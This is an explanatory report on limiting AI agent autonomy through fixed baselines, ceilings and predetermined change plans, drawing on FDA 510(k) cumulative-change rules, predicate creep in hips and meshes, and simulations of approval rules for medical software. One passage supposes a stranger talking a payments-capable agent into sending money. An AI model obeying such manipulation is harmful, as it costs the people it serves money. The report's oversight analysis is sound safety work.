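# Fixed baselines and predetermined change plans as limits on AI agent autonomy

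## How small changes add up, and what a fixed baseline measures

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can search a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment, usually over several steps and towards a goal that a user has set. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the term has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent practically, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

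An agent's autonomy covers which actions it may take without a person's approval, up to what amount, for how long and with what access. The organisation that runs the agent sets these limits and tends to loosen them as the agent builds a good record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Each loosening can look too small to justify a new safety assessment, but two years of them may leave the agent with a combination of permissions that nobody has assessed.

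Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. One of their answers is to compare every change with a fixed baseline, the last fully assessed and approved version, and not just with the previous version.

### The limits on one agent

A customer-service agent at an online shop might read complaints, look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 on its own. For larger refunds, it would prepare the refund and a member of staff would decide. This set-up is ordinary, and Macha, whose software builds support agents, gives the same $50 rule as a sample instruction. *Set up two-party approvals*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, describes settings that would enforce the rule. An administrator can require approval for refunds above a chosen amount, for requests that come from an agent, or when requests arrive faster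 than a set rate.

The $50 cap per refund is only one of the limits on this agent. The shop also decides which actions the agent may take (issuing refunds, for example, but not cancelling subscriptions) and which of them need approval first. It may cap refunds per hour, and it can let the agent work through the night or only while staff are at their desks. The agent's access can also be limited, and IMDA distinguishes agents that can only read data from those that can change it, and tools confined to a sandbox from tools that reach internal or outside systems.

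It also matters whether anyone can undo what the agent has done. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for levels of permitted autonomy, treats reversibility as shrinking as autonomy rises. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) instead treats it as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. This seems the better account for the refund agent, since a manager's approval doesn't make a refund easier to recover. In practice, a limit on irreversible actions therefore restricts which actions the agent may take alone. Such actions are rare so far. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million sampled tool calls and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible.

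Many researchers use "autonomy" for only part of this. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish it from "agency", which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines five autonomy levels independently of action permissions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe an agent's boundary along four axes: how much it does alone, where it works, what it may do and what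 contains it. The narrow sense of autonomy is useful to designers, but the wide sense is better for studying how changes accumulate, because an agent can gain as much from a new tool as from the removal of an approval step.

### Eight raises of 25%

Suppose the refund agent does well. eesel AI's *How to automate refund requests with AI (a support-team guide)*, a vendor's advice page, tells companies to start narrow and to widen the dollar cap and the refund categories after seeing how the agent behaves. The shop follows this advice and raises its $50 limit by 25% every quarter for two years. It also has a safety rule that requires a review of any change that at least doubles the limit. The rule does not specify which earlier limit the new one should be compared with, and that choice determines whether a review is required.

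| Raise | New limit | Ratio to the last version | Ratio to the original $50 | Ratio to a baseline reset after each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | $78.13 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | $97.66 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 4 | $122.07 | 1.25 | 2.44 (review) | 2.44 (review) |
| 5 | $152.59 | 1.25 | 3.05 (review) | 1.25 |
| 6 | $190.73 | 1.25 | 3.81 (review) | 1.56 |
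| 7 | $238.42 | 1.25 | 4.77 (review) | 1.95 |
| 8 | $298.02 | 1.25 | 5.96 (review) | 2.44 (review) |

Under last-version comparison, which measures a change only against the version just before it, the limit reaches about $298, almost six times its starting value, without triggering the review. It could reach $3,000 the same way. The steps don't have to be small either, since three raises of 99% take the limit from $50 to $394 without a review.

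With the fixed baseline of $50, the fourth raise triggers the review, at about $122. In general, if each raise multiplies the limit by 1 + *r* and the rule requires review at *K* times the baseline, the review comes at the first *n* for which (1 + *r*)ⁿ ≥ *K*. Raises of 5% delay the review until the fifteenth raise, but the unreviewed limit still stays below $100. A fixed baseline therefore caps the total unreviewed growth, however small the shop makes each raise.

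After the reviewers approve the fourth raise, to $122.07, the shop can leave the baseline at $50, in which case every later raise also needs a review, for five reviews in all. Or it can reset the baseline to $122.07 and measure later raises against that, so the next review comes at the eighth raise. There is a fair case for resetting, since the reviewers assessed the agent at $122.07 and a review every quarter may be more than the risk warrants.

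Resetting the baseline is also the arrangement's weak point. A shop that resets after every change is, in effect, back to comparing each version only with the last one. The threshold of two therefore protects very little if a quick signature counts as the full assessment required for a reset.

### Reviews without a ceiling

If the baseline resets after each review, the shop holds two reviews in two years, and nothing in its rule prevents a third from approving $728 at the twelfth raise or a fourth from approving $1,776 at the sixteenth. Each group of reviewers sees a limit about 2.4 times the one the previous group approved, and may well find that increase tolerable every time. A cumulative-change rule, such as the one the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medical devices, requires people to review the changes but gives them no criterion for refusing.

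A ceiling is a limit that no sequence of permitted changes may pass without a new assessment, and approving a smaller step doesn't move it. If the shop had set a ceiling of $150, the fifth raise would have hit it, even though that raise was only 25% above a newly approved baseline. To go further, the shop would have had to reconsider whether an agent should give out that much money on its own. Feng and colleagues propose a similar limit for autonomy as a whole, a third-party certificate that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Hsu and colleagues want platforms that host many agents to enforce such a maximum in software. Stripe offers a small-scale version of this enforcement by letting an administrator set a rule that blocks an action outright instead of sending it for approval. But an administrator can also lift the block, so the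 strength of the ceiling depends on how tightly editing of the rule is controlled.

A limit on total added risk instead measures changes by the expected loss they add. Suppose the agent issues 2,000 refunds a month, gets 1% of them wrong and loses $30 on each mistake, for an expected loss of $600 a month. After the fourth raise, it issues 2,500 refunds and loses $60 on each mistake, so at the same error rate the expected loss is $1,500. If the shop allows at most $1,000 of added monthly loss over the baseline, it has used $900, and any further changes to the refund amount, the opening hours or the agent's access can add only $100 in total. This lets the shop count different kinds of changes against the same limit. However, the 1% error rate is an estimate, and it could become useless overnight if a fraud ring learns the refund limit.

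The shop could also ask its reviewers to approve a plan in advance that allows raises of up to 25%, each only after an audit of the last 1,000 refunds finds fewer than five errors, and none beyond $150. Medical-device regulators call such a document a predetermined change control plan. The reviewers make their judgement before anyone has seen the agent handle $122. Whether the plan restrains the agent depends on what they write into it. Without the $150 cap, the same plan would authorise the whole climb to $298 with no further review, provided that the agent kept passing its audits.

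### Changes that have no percentage

This arithmetic works only when there is a number to multiply. If the shop lets the agent cancel subscriptions without asking first, the change removes an approval step. That step is either there or not, so "at least double" has no meaning for it.

The size of the change depends on what the approvers were doing. If staff used to reject one cancellation in twenty, the agent will now carry out those too. If staff clicked "approve" on everything, removing the step changes almost nothing at first, because the agent already had that autonomy. Feng and colleagues similarly note that an agent that can earn revenue and needs only a simple approval from the user has risks similar to those of one that needs no approval. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond, since few overrides may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But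 reviewers would also rarely override a very good agent, so the shop would have to check a sample of approved cases independently to tell the two apart.

Removing approval steps can improve safety. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that when there are many actions to review, approving each one makes reviewers complacent and catches fewer errors than auditing a sample within well-chosen limits. If that is right, a rule that treats every lost approval step as a loss of safety will sometimes push companies toward less safe choices. The paper also calls for each widening of the limits to be recorded as a named person's decision. Those records would show each change but would not measure how far the agent has moved in total from its starting point.

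Putting everything into one number does not solve the problem either. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how much an organisation gets out of AI, computes an "autonomy mass" for each interaction *i* in a period *p*:

*u*ᵢ,ₚ = ω_τ · AgentTurnsᵢ,ₚ + ω_h · ActiveRunHoursᵢ,ₚ

Here the agent turns are the steps the model takes without user intervention, the run hours are its active working time, and the two ω are weights. The framework then takes a logarithm of the period's total so that very long runs do not dominate. A $298 refund scores the same as a $50 refund that takes as many steps and as much time. The framework is not meant for safety, so this is not a fault, but the example shows that a single measure can miss a safety problem.

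Several limits can also loosen together. An agent that may refund $50 at a time, twenty times an hour, for eight hours unattended can pay out at most $8,000 before anyone looks. Raising each of the three limits by 25% increases that maximum to $15,625, and a second 25% raise increases it to about $30,500. Each limit is now 1.56 times its baseline, so a rule that checks them one by one does not trigger a review, even though the possible loss has grown 3.8 times. Comparing against a fixed baseline reveals this growth only if someone also measures the limits in combination.

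Real deployments do widen in several directions at once. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began rolling out coding agents in October 2025, in phases that IMDA describes. At first, only GovTech's own staff used them, on low-risk systems and without the protocol that connects agents to outside tools. The second phase brings in developers from other agencies, then vendors and contractors. It also allows connections to approved tools and lets users opt for sandboxes in which agents run some commands without constantly asking for permission. GovTech prepared new controls and tested its safeguards by attacking them before expanding the rollout, but no percentage expresses how far phase two is from phase one. IMDA's general advice is to sort changes by kind. A refined prompt may need only a light review, while a change in autonomy may call for a full one. This approach would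 catch the removal of an approval step, but it sets no threshold for the combined effect of many changes that each received only a light review.

Some of the growth happens without any decision by the organisation. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose gradually to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Part of the rise may reflect people changing a cautious default to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than simply stopped watching. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task also rose, by about 25% on average in seven months.

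Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent operating within its bounds can later slip out of them "without any explicit institutional decision". A baseline that records only settings would miss this. The refund agent's baseline would also have to record how the agent worked when the reviewers approved it: how many refunds it issued a day, how large they were, how long it ran unattended, and how often staff rejected its proposals.

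## The FDA's rule on cumulative changes to cleared devices

A manufacturer of infusion pumps or heart monitors may change its software many times after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the product for sale. The FDA reviews only some of these changes before they reach patients. To decide which need review, the manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared. The rule therefore works like the refund shop's fixed baseline with a reset after each review.

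The rule covers devices that come to market through a 510(k), an application named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The applicant must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, one already legally on sale, but doesn't have to prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) explains that substantial equivalence supports only a comparative conclusion, namely that the new device shares the predicate's intended use, adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well.

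### The test for a new application

Federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a manufacturer to file a new 510(k) before it sells a device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or with a major change in intended use. The intended use is the purpose for which the FDA authorised the device, including who uses it.

The FDA interprets this paragraph in two guidance documents from October 2017, one on changes in general and the other, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), on software changes. The requirement to file depends on what a change could do, so successful tests afterwards don't exempt a manufacturer. But if a manufacturer decides that it need not file and routine tests then give unexpected results, it has to reconsider that decision. A manufacturer has to file for a change that makes its device significantly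 safer, just as it would for one that makes the device significantly more dangerous.

Neither document gives a number for "significantly". At an FDA webinar for manufacturers (FDA, 2017), a caller said they had looked for a definition and not found one. Linda Ricci, who then led the digital-health work of the office that reviewed devices, answered that the FDA had given no number or percentage because it wanted manufacturers to judge what was significant for their own products. This is reasonable for an agency that regulates both ventilators and laboratory software, but it lets two manufacturers make the same change and reach opposite decisions. The refund shop's threshold of "at least double" is cruder, but it is clear when the shop has crossed it.

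The test is still in force. In March 2024 the FDA amended a neighbouring paragraph to exempt changes that follow a predetermined change control plan it has cleared, matching an exemption that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code (Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments*, 2024). The FDA still listed the software guidance as final in June 2026, and its device centre's agenda, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, includes no revision of it. But on 2 February 2026 the FDA adopted an international standard, ISO 13485, in place of most of the quality-system rules that the guidance cites. A footnote in the FDA's *Hemodialysis Blood Tubing Sets* (2026) describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar when taken as a whole.

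### From version A to version E

The seventh of the guidance's ten guiding principles fixes the baseline. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it compares the result with the "original device", which the FDA defines as the version in the most recently cleared 510(k). If the device was on sale before 28 May 1976 and the FDA has never cleared a later version, the manufacturer compares the result with the version sold before that date. The manufacturer should file a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold, and until then it only has to document them.

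Rebecca Nipper, another official at the FDA webinar, gave an example. Suppose the FDA has cleared version A of a device, and the manufacturer has since released versions B and C, neither of which needed a new 510(k). When the manufacturer plans version D, it compares D with A, so the changes made in B and C count too. It may have to file a new 510(k) for D even if the change from C to D is no bigger than the earlier ones.

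The baseline is the version of the device submitted for clearance, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by changing the device during review. A caller asked about a manufacturer that files in April, alters the device over the summer and receives clearance in September. Ricci replied that the FDA has cleared the April version, so the summer alterations count as changes to it.

Under the sixth principle, the manufacturer must assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. This would help when the refund agent's limits on amount, hourly rate and unattended hours all loosen at once. But the guidance gives no formula for combining different kinds of changes, so the manufacturer has to identify the combination that matters and judge its effect.

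Under the ninth principle, the application for version D must also describe what changed in B and C, if the first application would have covered such details. For example, it must describe a reworded safety warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board. The manufacturer may immediately release independent changes that need no clearance, and it then describes them in the application as well. The FDA's reviewer therefore sees most of the changes between A and D, including those that nobody outside the company has examined.

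Ricci said that if version E later needs its own 510(k), the FDA wouldn't expect the manufacturer to list the changes in B and C again. The FDA still has that history in the earlier application, but the reviewer of E receives an account that begins at D and would have to look up how much the device has changed since A.

Manufacturers can also reset the baseline early. Some file what the industry calls a catch-up 510(k), which tells the FDA about accumulated small changes even though none of them required a filing. Nipper said that the FDA knew of the practice and that the guidance didn't address it. A catch-up filing lets the FDA see changes it might otherwise not have seen for years. But if the FDA clears it, the updated version becomes the new baseline, and the manufacturer compares later changes with that version instead of the earlier one.

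### The flowchart and the question about safeguards

The manufacturer works through a flowchart of four questions to decide whether a software change requires a filing. The first two cover changes that only strengthen cybersecurity and changes that only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared. In either case, the manufacturer records its reasoning and proceeds without filing.

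Under Question 3a, the manufacturer probably has to file if a change creates or alters a hazard that could cause significant harm and that the safeguards in the last cleared device don't already control. Significant harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer adds a measurement to a brain activity monitor. An error in calculating it could lead a doctor to misdiagnose a patient, so the manufacturer files.

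Question 3b is whether a change creates, alters or makes necessary a risk control for a situation that could cause significant harm. In the FDA's example, a surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The robot stops too often for no good reason, so the manufacturer widens the permitted movement at the tip of the instrument. The manufacturer has to file even though its own analysis shows that the wider tolerance is still safe, because it has loosened a safeguard that the cleared device relied on. In a companion example, the manufacturer reduces the false stops by calculating the movement better and keeps the original tolerance, so it does not have to file under Question 3b.

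Another example is closer to an AI agent. A laboratory analyser receives blood samples whose identification codes sometimes contain invalid characters. An operator has been checking the codes by hand, and the check was adequate. The manufacturer automates it, so that the software detects a bad code, warns the operator and withholds the result. Although this looks like an improvement, the manufacturer has to file, because if the software misses a bad code, a patient could receive someone else's result. It could skip the filing if it only added a redundant safeguard to ones that already worked, such as printing the patient's name on every page of a report that already carried identifying details.

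Question 4 covers clinical functions and performance. The FDA gives two examples of analysers changed to process samples faster. A manufacturer that gains 20% by shortening the chemical reaction has to file, but one that gains 5% by carrying samples to the needle more quickly doesn't. The FDA's reasoning depends on how the time was saved rather than how much, because only the shorter reaction could make the test less accurate.

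The FDA lists further considerations after the four questions. The most relevant to AI concerns the core algorithm, the part of the software that does the device's main job. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of this algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because it might affect performance indirectly.

### Who decides

The manufacturer answers all of these questions itself. If it decides that it doesn't need to submit a new 510(k), it records its reasons in its own files and sells the changed device. The FDA may find out later, when an inspector asks for the records or a new 510(k) describes the change. Nipper told manufacturers at the FDA webinar that the record should let an inspector follow the reasoning, and that highlighting the flowchart or answering "yes" and "no" without justification wouldn't be enough.

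A manufacturer has an interest in answering "no", because a "yes" means it can't sell the changed version until the FDA clears it, and the FDA may refuse. The FDA can inspect the manufacturer's files, and a manufacturer in doubt can ask the agency for advice. But the public 510(k) database doesn't show how often companies get the decision wrong, because it doesn't include changes documented only in their own files. To measure the error rate, someone would have to independently redo a sample of these decisions.

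The refund shop would have the same conflict of interest if the team that wants a higher limit also decided whether the increase needs a review. The shop could reduce the conflict by giving that decision to someone with no stake in the agent's sales figures, but the FDA's rule doesn't require even that of device manufacturers.

### The refund agent under the FDA's test

Suppose the shop adopts the FDA's test, with its last assessed agent in place of the last cleared device. It must set its own definition of significant harm, and chooses a loss of $5,000 or more. The shop can then use the FDA's questions to sort its possible changes roughly as follows.

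| Change to the agent | Question that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that let it refund $60 when the limit was $50 | 2: return to specification | Record |
| Let it change the bank account that receives a refund | 3a: new risk | Review |
| Add a second fraud check to one that already works | 3b: redundant safeguard | Record |
| Let it cancel subscriptions without approval | 3b: changed safeguard | Review, if wrong cancellations could cost $5,000 |
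| Raise the refund limit from $50 to $62.50 | 3b or 4 | Depends on how the shop describes the risk |
| Replace the underlying AI model and keep every limit | Core algorithm | Probably review |

The test works best on the cancellation approval, because question 3b needs no ratio. If staff approval was a risk control, removing it triggers a review at once, just as the analyser's manufacturer had to file when it automated an adequate manual check. The review is required even if removing the step makes the agent safer, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues it sometimes will. The shop would then put that argument to its reviewers instead of accepting it on its own authority.

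All of this depends on the shop's original assessment. If it lists staff approval as a safeguard against costly mistakes, question 3b applies. If it describes approval as a courtesy to customers, or doesn't mention it, the shop can remove the approval step and truthfully report that no risk control has changed. A company that expects to loosen approvals later therefore has a reason to leave them out of the first assessment.

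Raising the limit is harder to classify. The shop could describe the hazard as a single mistaken refund. A mistake of $62.50 is far below $5,000, so question 3b doesn't apply, and one raise of 25% is unlikely to count as a significant change in performance under question 4. Only the cumulative comparison with the $50 baseline will eventually require a review. The FDA's test has no numerical threshold, so the shop has to choose one. If it keeps its old threshold of a doubled limit, the review again comes at the fourth raise, at $122, but if it waits for a fivefold increase, the review comes at the eighth.

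The shop could instead describe the hazard as a fraud ring that targets the agent through the night. The original limits already allow a loss of $8,000 in one night, and the first raise increases that to $10,000. Under this description, the limit is a safeguard against significant harm, and the shop has widened it, much as the surgical robot's manufacturer widened its tolerance. Every raise therefore needs a review. This second description seems better, since the limit exists mainly to contain repeated or deliberate abuse. But the shop writes the description, and the first one lets it make three raises without a review.

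Under this test, a good record also doesn't exempt an agent from review, though people often cite one as a reason to give an agent more freedom. A shop that had audited 1,000 refunds and found almost no errors could submit that result as evidence, but under the FDA's approach it would still have to ask the reviewers unless a predetermined change control plan covered the change.

The test misses growth in an agent's autonomy that comes from changes in how people supervise it. The regulation applies when a manufacturer is about to change its device. If staff gradually stop checking refunds before approving them, or users come to rely on automatic approval, the regulation doesn't apply because the agent itself stays the same. The shop would have to treat the shift in supervision as a change in its own right, and nothing in the flowchart would prompt it to do so.

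### Clearances built on clearances

When the FDA clears version D, D becomes the baseline for E. The FDA could in principle stop changes from accumulating by refusing to clear D. But its reviewer also makes a comparison, judging whether D is substantially equivalent to a predicate, which may be a recent product that was itself cleared this way. According to the FDA's webinar slides *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer compares a changed device with its own last cleared version to find out whether it must file, and with a predicate to obtain clearance. (Congress added a special rule for predicates that have a change plan.) Neither comparison leads back to a version whose safety was established directly.

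Through repeated clearances, each based on a slightly different predicate, a device may end up bearing little resemblance to the one for which scientific evidence exists. Lefkovich and Rothenberg call this predicate creep. Statisticians worry about a related problem, bio-creep, in which quality gradually declines because each new version need only be about as good as the one before it.

A device's intended use should limit how far it can change, but that limit fails if the people applying it keep broadening its terms. Nipper explained at the FDA webinar that a device with a new intended use no longer qualifies for a 510(k), however small the change that led to it. But Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite earlier research that found the key terms lacked clear official definitions. Applicants interpreted them generously, reviewers applied them inconsistently, and the FDA cleared heavily altered and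 even novel devices as equivalent to old ones.

To see creep in a real product, Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in February 2009. Its tree contains 50 different devices, which appear as predicates 2,618 times across the lines of descent. They compared the devices by product code, which the FDA uses to group devices by use and technology, because comparing the technology of each device would have taken far longer and required data that often isn't public. The tree contains 15 codes, and 17 of the devices, counting the Si itself, share the code for computer-controlled surgical instruments. Intuitive Surgical, the Si's manufacturer, makes all 17, and the FDA cleared them within nine years. Further back, the tree divides into groups of simpler tools, such as general instruments for keyhole surgery and devices that freeze tissue.

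The codes are a rough measure, because a change of code may reflect filing habits as much as technology. One ancestor, a device for positioning an endoscope, falls under the code for powered operating tables. The tree still shows how a large jump can happen under a rule that allows only small differences. An applicant can combine features from several established kinds of device into a kind that has no predecessor.

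The metal-on-metal hip shows the harm this can do. Surgeons had used hips with metal on both surfaces since the 1930s. As *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* recounts, a metal-on-plastic design from the late 1950s largely replaced them because patients needed fewer early repeat operations. In a 2013 study that Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarise, Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of a later metal-on-metal model, the DePuy ASR XL, across five decades. It combined three characteristics that its manufacturer had matched to different predicates. Each predicate seemed safe on the basis of trials or past use, so the combination went on sale without clinical testing of its own. The manufacturer later had to recall the hip because it shed particles. According to *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants*,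 thousands of patients with metal-on-metal hips may have had high exposure to toxic metals, and the Australian health authorities identified the problem first.

An agent's permissions can combine in the same way. One approved agent may read customers' messages, another may look up their bank details and a third may send payments. If a fourth agent can do all three, a stranger who writes to it may be able to talk it into sending money. A reviewer who checks each permission against the agent that already has it will find nothing new.

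The largest of these studies concerns surgical mesh, a net-like implant that supports weak tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) examined all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced their predicates as far back as the FDA's website allowed. Seventy-four of the meshes named their predicates. A typical mesh cited only one, but the median number of ancestors was 33, spread over an average of seven generations. The immediate predicates had been on the market for an average of only about four and a half years, but Zargar and Carr traced 52 of the 74 meshes to products that were on sale before 1976, when the law did not yet require proof of safety and effectiveness.

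They also examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, since a flaw in one of these could spread furthest. None had clinical data in the FDA's public summaries, and six had no summary at all, although the law requires the evidence to be public. Someone may still have run tests, but without the records outsiders can't check what the later clearances rest on.

Three of the 400 ancestors were recalled for design or material flaws. They had been on the market for between three and five years by then, long enough for other meshes to cite them. Of the 74 recent meshes, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three, and five descended from all three. These descendants could stay on sale after the recalls. An organisation that resets its baselines would need a rule for what happens to later approvals when an earlier one turns out to be wrong. If the shop discovers that its reviewers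 were wrong to approve the agent at $122, every later approval that used $122 as its baseline is also in doubt, and somebody has to reopen it.

### What the chains leave open, and the case for the route

Zargar and Carr didn't test whether the 12 descendants harmed more patients than the other 62 meshes. A mesh descended from a recalled one may not share its flaw, because it may have copied a different feature. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that loosely defined claims of equivalence make inherited flaws hard to measure. We would also expect some links to recalled products in such a densely connected family. Surgical technique and the general risks of operations also account for some of the harm.

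The evidence from recall rates is inconclusive. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 10.8% of surgical meshes and similar tissue products, more than double the rate for lasers and other energy devices. But another study found a similar rate, 10.7%, for orthopaedic devices, and the difference from lasers could reflect the risks of leaving something inside the body.

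*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that about 4.3% of 510(k) devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall, and that devices whose predicates had a present or past recall were more likely to be recalled later. This association is the most direct evidence that flaws pass down the chain of predicates. It could also arise because certain types of device are dangerous, which would lead to more recalls among both predicates and their successors. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare devices of the same type and check whether the recalled descendant failed in the same way as its ancestor.

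These family trees include only products for which someone filed a 510(k). They show what happens when baselines keep resetting, but not whether manufacturers compare their unfiled changes honestly with the last cleared version. The hip and mesh cases are therefore poor evidence against the part of the rule that requires this comparison, but fairly good evidence that reviewers can leave important questions unasked across a series of comparative reviews.

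The 510(k) route has a serious defence. The alternative for riskier devices is premarket approval, in which the manufacturer has to supply evidence for the device itself. The scoping review reports that premarket approval costs more and takes longer, and that strict requirements could hold back innovation. Longer reviews would delay improved devices as well as dangerous ones. Lefkovich and Rothenberg criticise the 510(k) route but accept that laboratory testing controls small-scale creep in most cases. They also report broad agreement among academics that comparison with a single predicate usually gives significant assurance. The doubts mostly concern devices that combine several predicates.

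This defence relies on the testing, and there is little public evidence of it. Liebeskind and colleagues, whom Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite, studied robotic surgical systems and found clinical data in only 19 clearances (7.3%) and no supporting data of any kind in 73 (27.9%). According to the scoping review, published research existed for just 17.5% of a random sample of 1,000 devices cleared through 510(k)s. Comparative review is probably sensible for a modest change to a well-tested device, but the FDA's procedure treats the seventh comparison in a row much like the first, even though the original evidence has become less relevant with every step.

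For one group of products, the FDA responded by no longer relying on the chain of predicates. In 2014, after a sharp rise in reported injuries, it moved to place mesh for the repair of pelvic organ prolapse in its highest risk class, as Zargar and Carr describe. Manufacturers then had to apply for premarket approval, even for meshes already on sale. In the terms of the refund example, the FDA set a ceiling on risk, above which resemblance to an approved product is no longer enough. It did so only after patients had been harmed. More general reforms are slower. The FDA's list for fiscal year 2026 still marks guidance on choosing predicates, on evidence for implants and on clinical data in 510(k)s as "Under Construction".

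Limits on what manufacturers may claim about a product don't necessarily limit how people use it. The FDA stated in 2019 that it had never cleared or approved surgical mesh for breast reconstruction, and it requires premarket approval of tissue-based meshes for that purpose. Manufacturers can't promote that use without approval, which requires clinical trials. According to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, no manufacturer had obtained approval for tissue-based meshes in breast reconstruction by early 2025, but surgeons were widely using them for it.

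## A simulation of approval rules for repeated software updates

The family trees of hips and meshes show that a long series of comparisons can go wrong, but they don't show how much quality each comparison lost, because nobody measured it. In a simulation, researchers know the true quality of every version and can see what a rule lets through. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules for medical software that learns from data, such as a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. (Jean Feng, a biostatistician, is not the Feng who co-wrote *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.)

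Feng, Emerson and Simon were responding to a discussion paper that the FDA published in 2019. It proposed that a manufacturer describe its planned changes and its method for checking them, and then release updates by that method without asking the agency again. The discussion paper gave no specific design for the method, so they compared several automatic rules, assuming that the manufacturer may propose anything, including worse versions. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) is the peer-reviewed version, published in the journal *Biometrics* with the same title, rules and simulations.

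### The margin and how small losses add up

The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly classifies as healthy. A developer can usually raise one while lowering the other by changing how readily the software flags a patient as ill, so an approval rule has to cover both.

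An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one of them rises. Write *m*ₖ(*f*) for the score of version *f* on measure *k*, and ε for the margin. Version *f*′ is then an acceptable replacement for *f* when

*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − ε for every *k*, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one *k*.

Statisticians call ε the non-inferiority margin. The idea comes from drug trials in which a company shows that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, rather than that it is better. In the simulations ε is 0.05, so sensitivity may fall from 0.79 to 0.74 if specificity rises at all. A margin of zero would allow no loss, so it would block a version that detects many more ill patients but wrongly flags one more healthy patient in a thousand.

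But a margin above zero makes bio-creep possible, because permitted losses can add up. With a margin of zero, if B may replace A and C may replace B, then C may also replace A. With a margin of 0.05, this no longer follows, because two permitted losses of 0.04 make a total loss of 0.08.

Feng, Emerson and Simon built a sequence of updates to exploit it. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025, half the margin, and raises the other by 0.0125, a quarter of the margin. The two measures swap with each update. The table shows the first four updates, with changes measured from the original version.

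| Update | Specificity | Sensitivity | Acceptable after the last version? | Acceptable after the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0250 | +0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −0.0250 | −0.0250 | Yes | No |

Every pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, although each update passes when compared with the version before it. Software that starts at about 0.79 on both measures would fall to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, after 46 such updates. If each update is instead compared with the original, the second one fails, well before either measure has lost 0.05, because neither measure is better than it was at the start.

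### Testing an update without knowing its true quality

In practice nobody knows a version's true scores, so a rule has to estimate them from patient data. The rules in the study assume that an update is unacceptable and approve it only if the data make this implausible. A test at the 5% level approves an unacceptable update at most one time in twenty. The test uses only data from patients who arrive after the manufacturer has proposed the update, because the manufacturer may have trained the software on data from earlier patients.

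The burden of proof determines whether a small sample helps or hurts the manufacturer. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, treats software that a manufacturer has retrained on new data. The manufacturer compares the software's performance with that of the last registered version, a fixed baseline, and has to file again if the difference is statistically significant. If sensitivity falls from 0.79 to 0.74 and the manufacturer measures each version on a separate group of 200 ill patients, a standard test won't find the difference significant, so the manufacturer won't have to file again. With 2,000 patients in each group, the test will find it significant. Under the acceptability test, the small sample would instead hold the update back.

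Even a well-designed test is more likely to make at least one error the more often it is used. Suppose a developer submits 20 unacceptable updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This problem is separate from bio-creep, which can occur even when every test gives the right answer.

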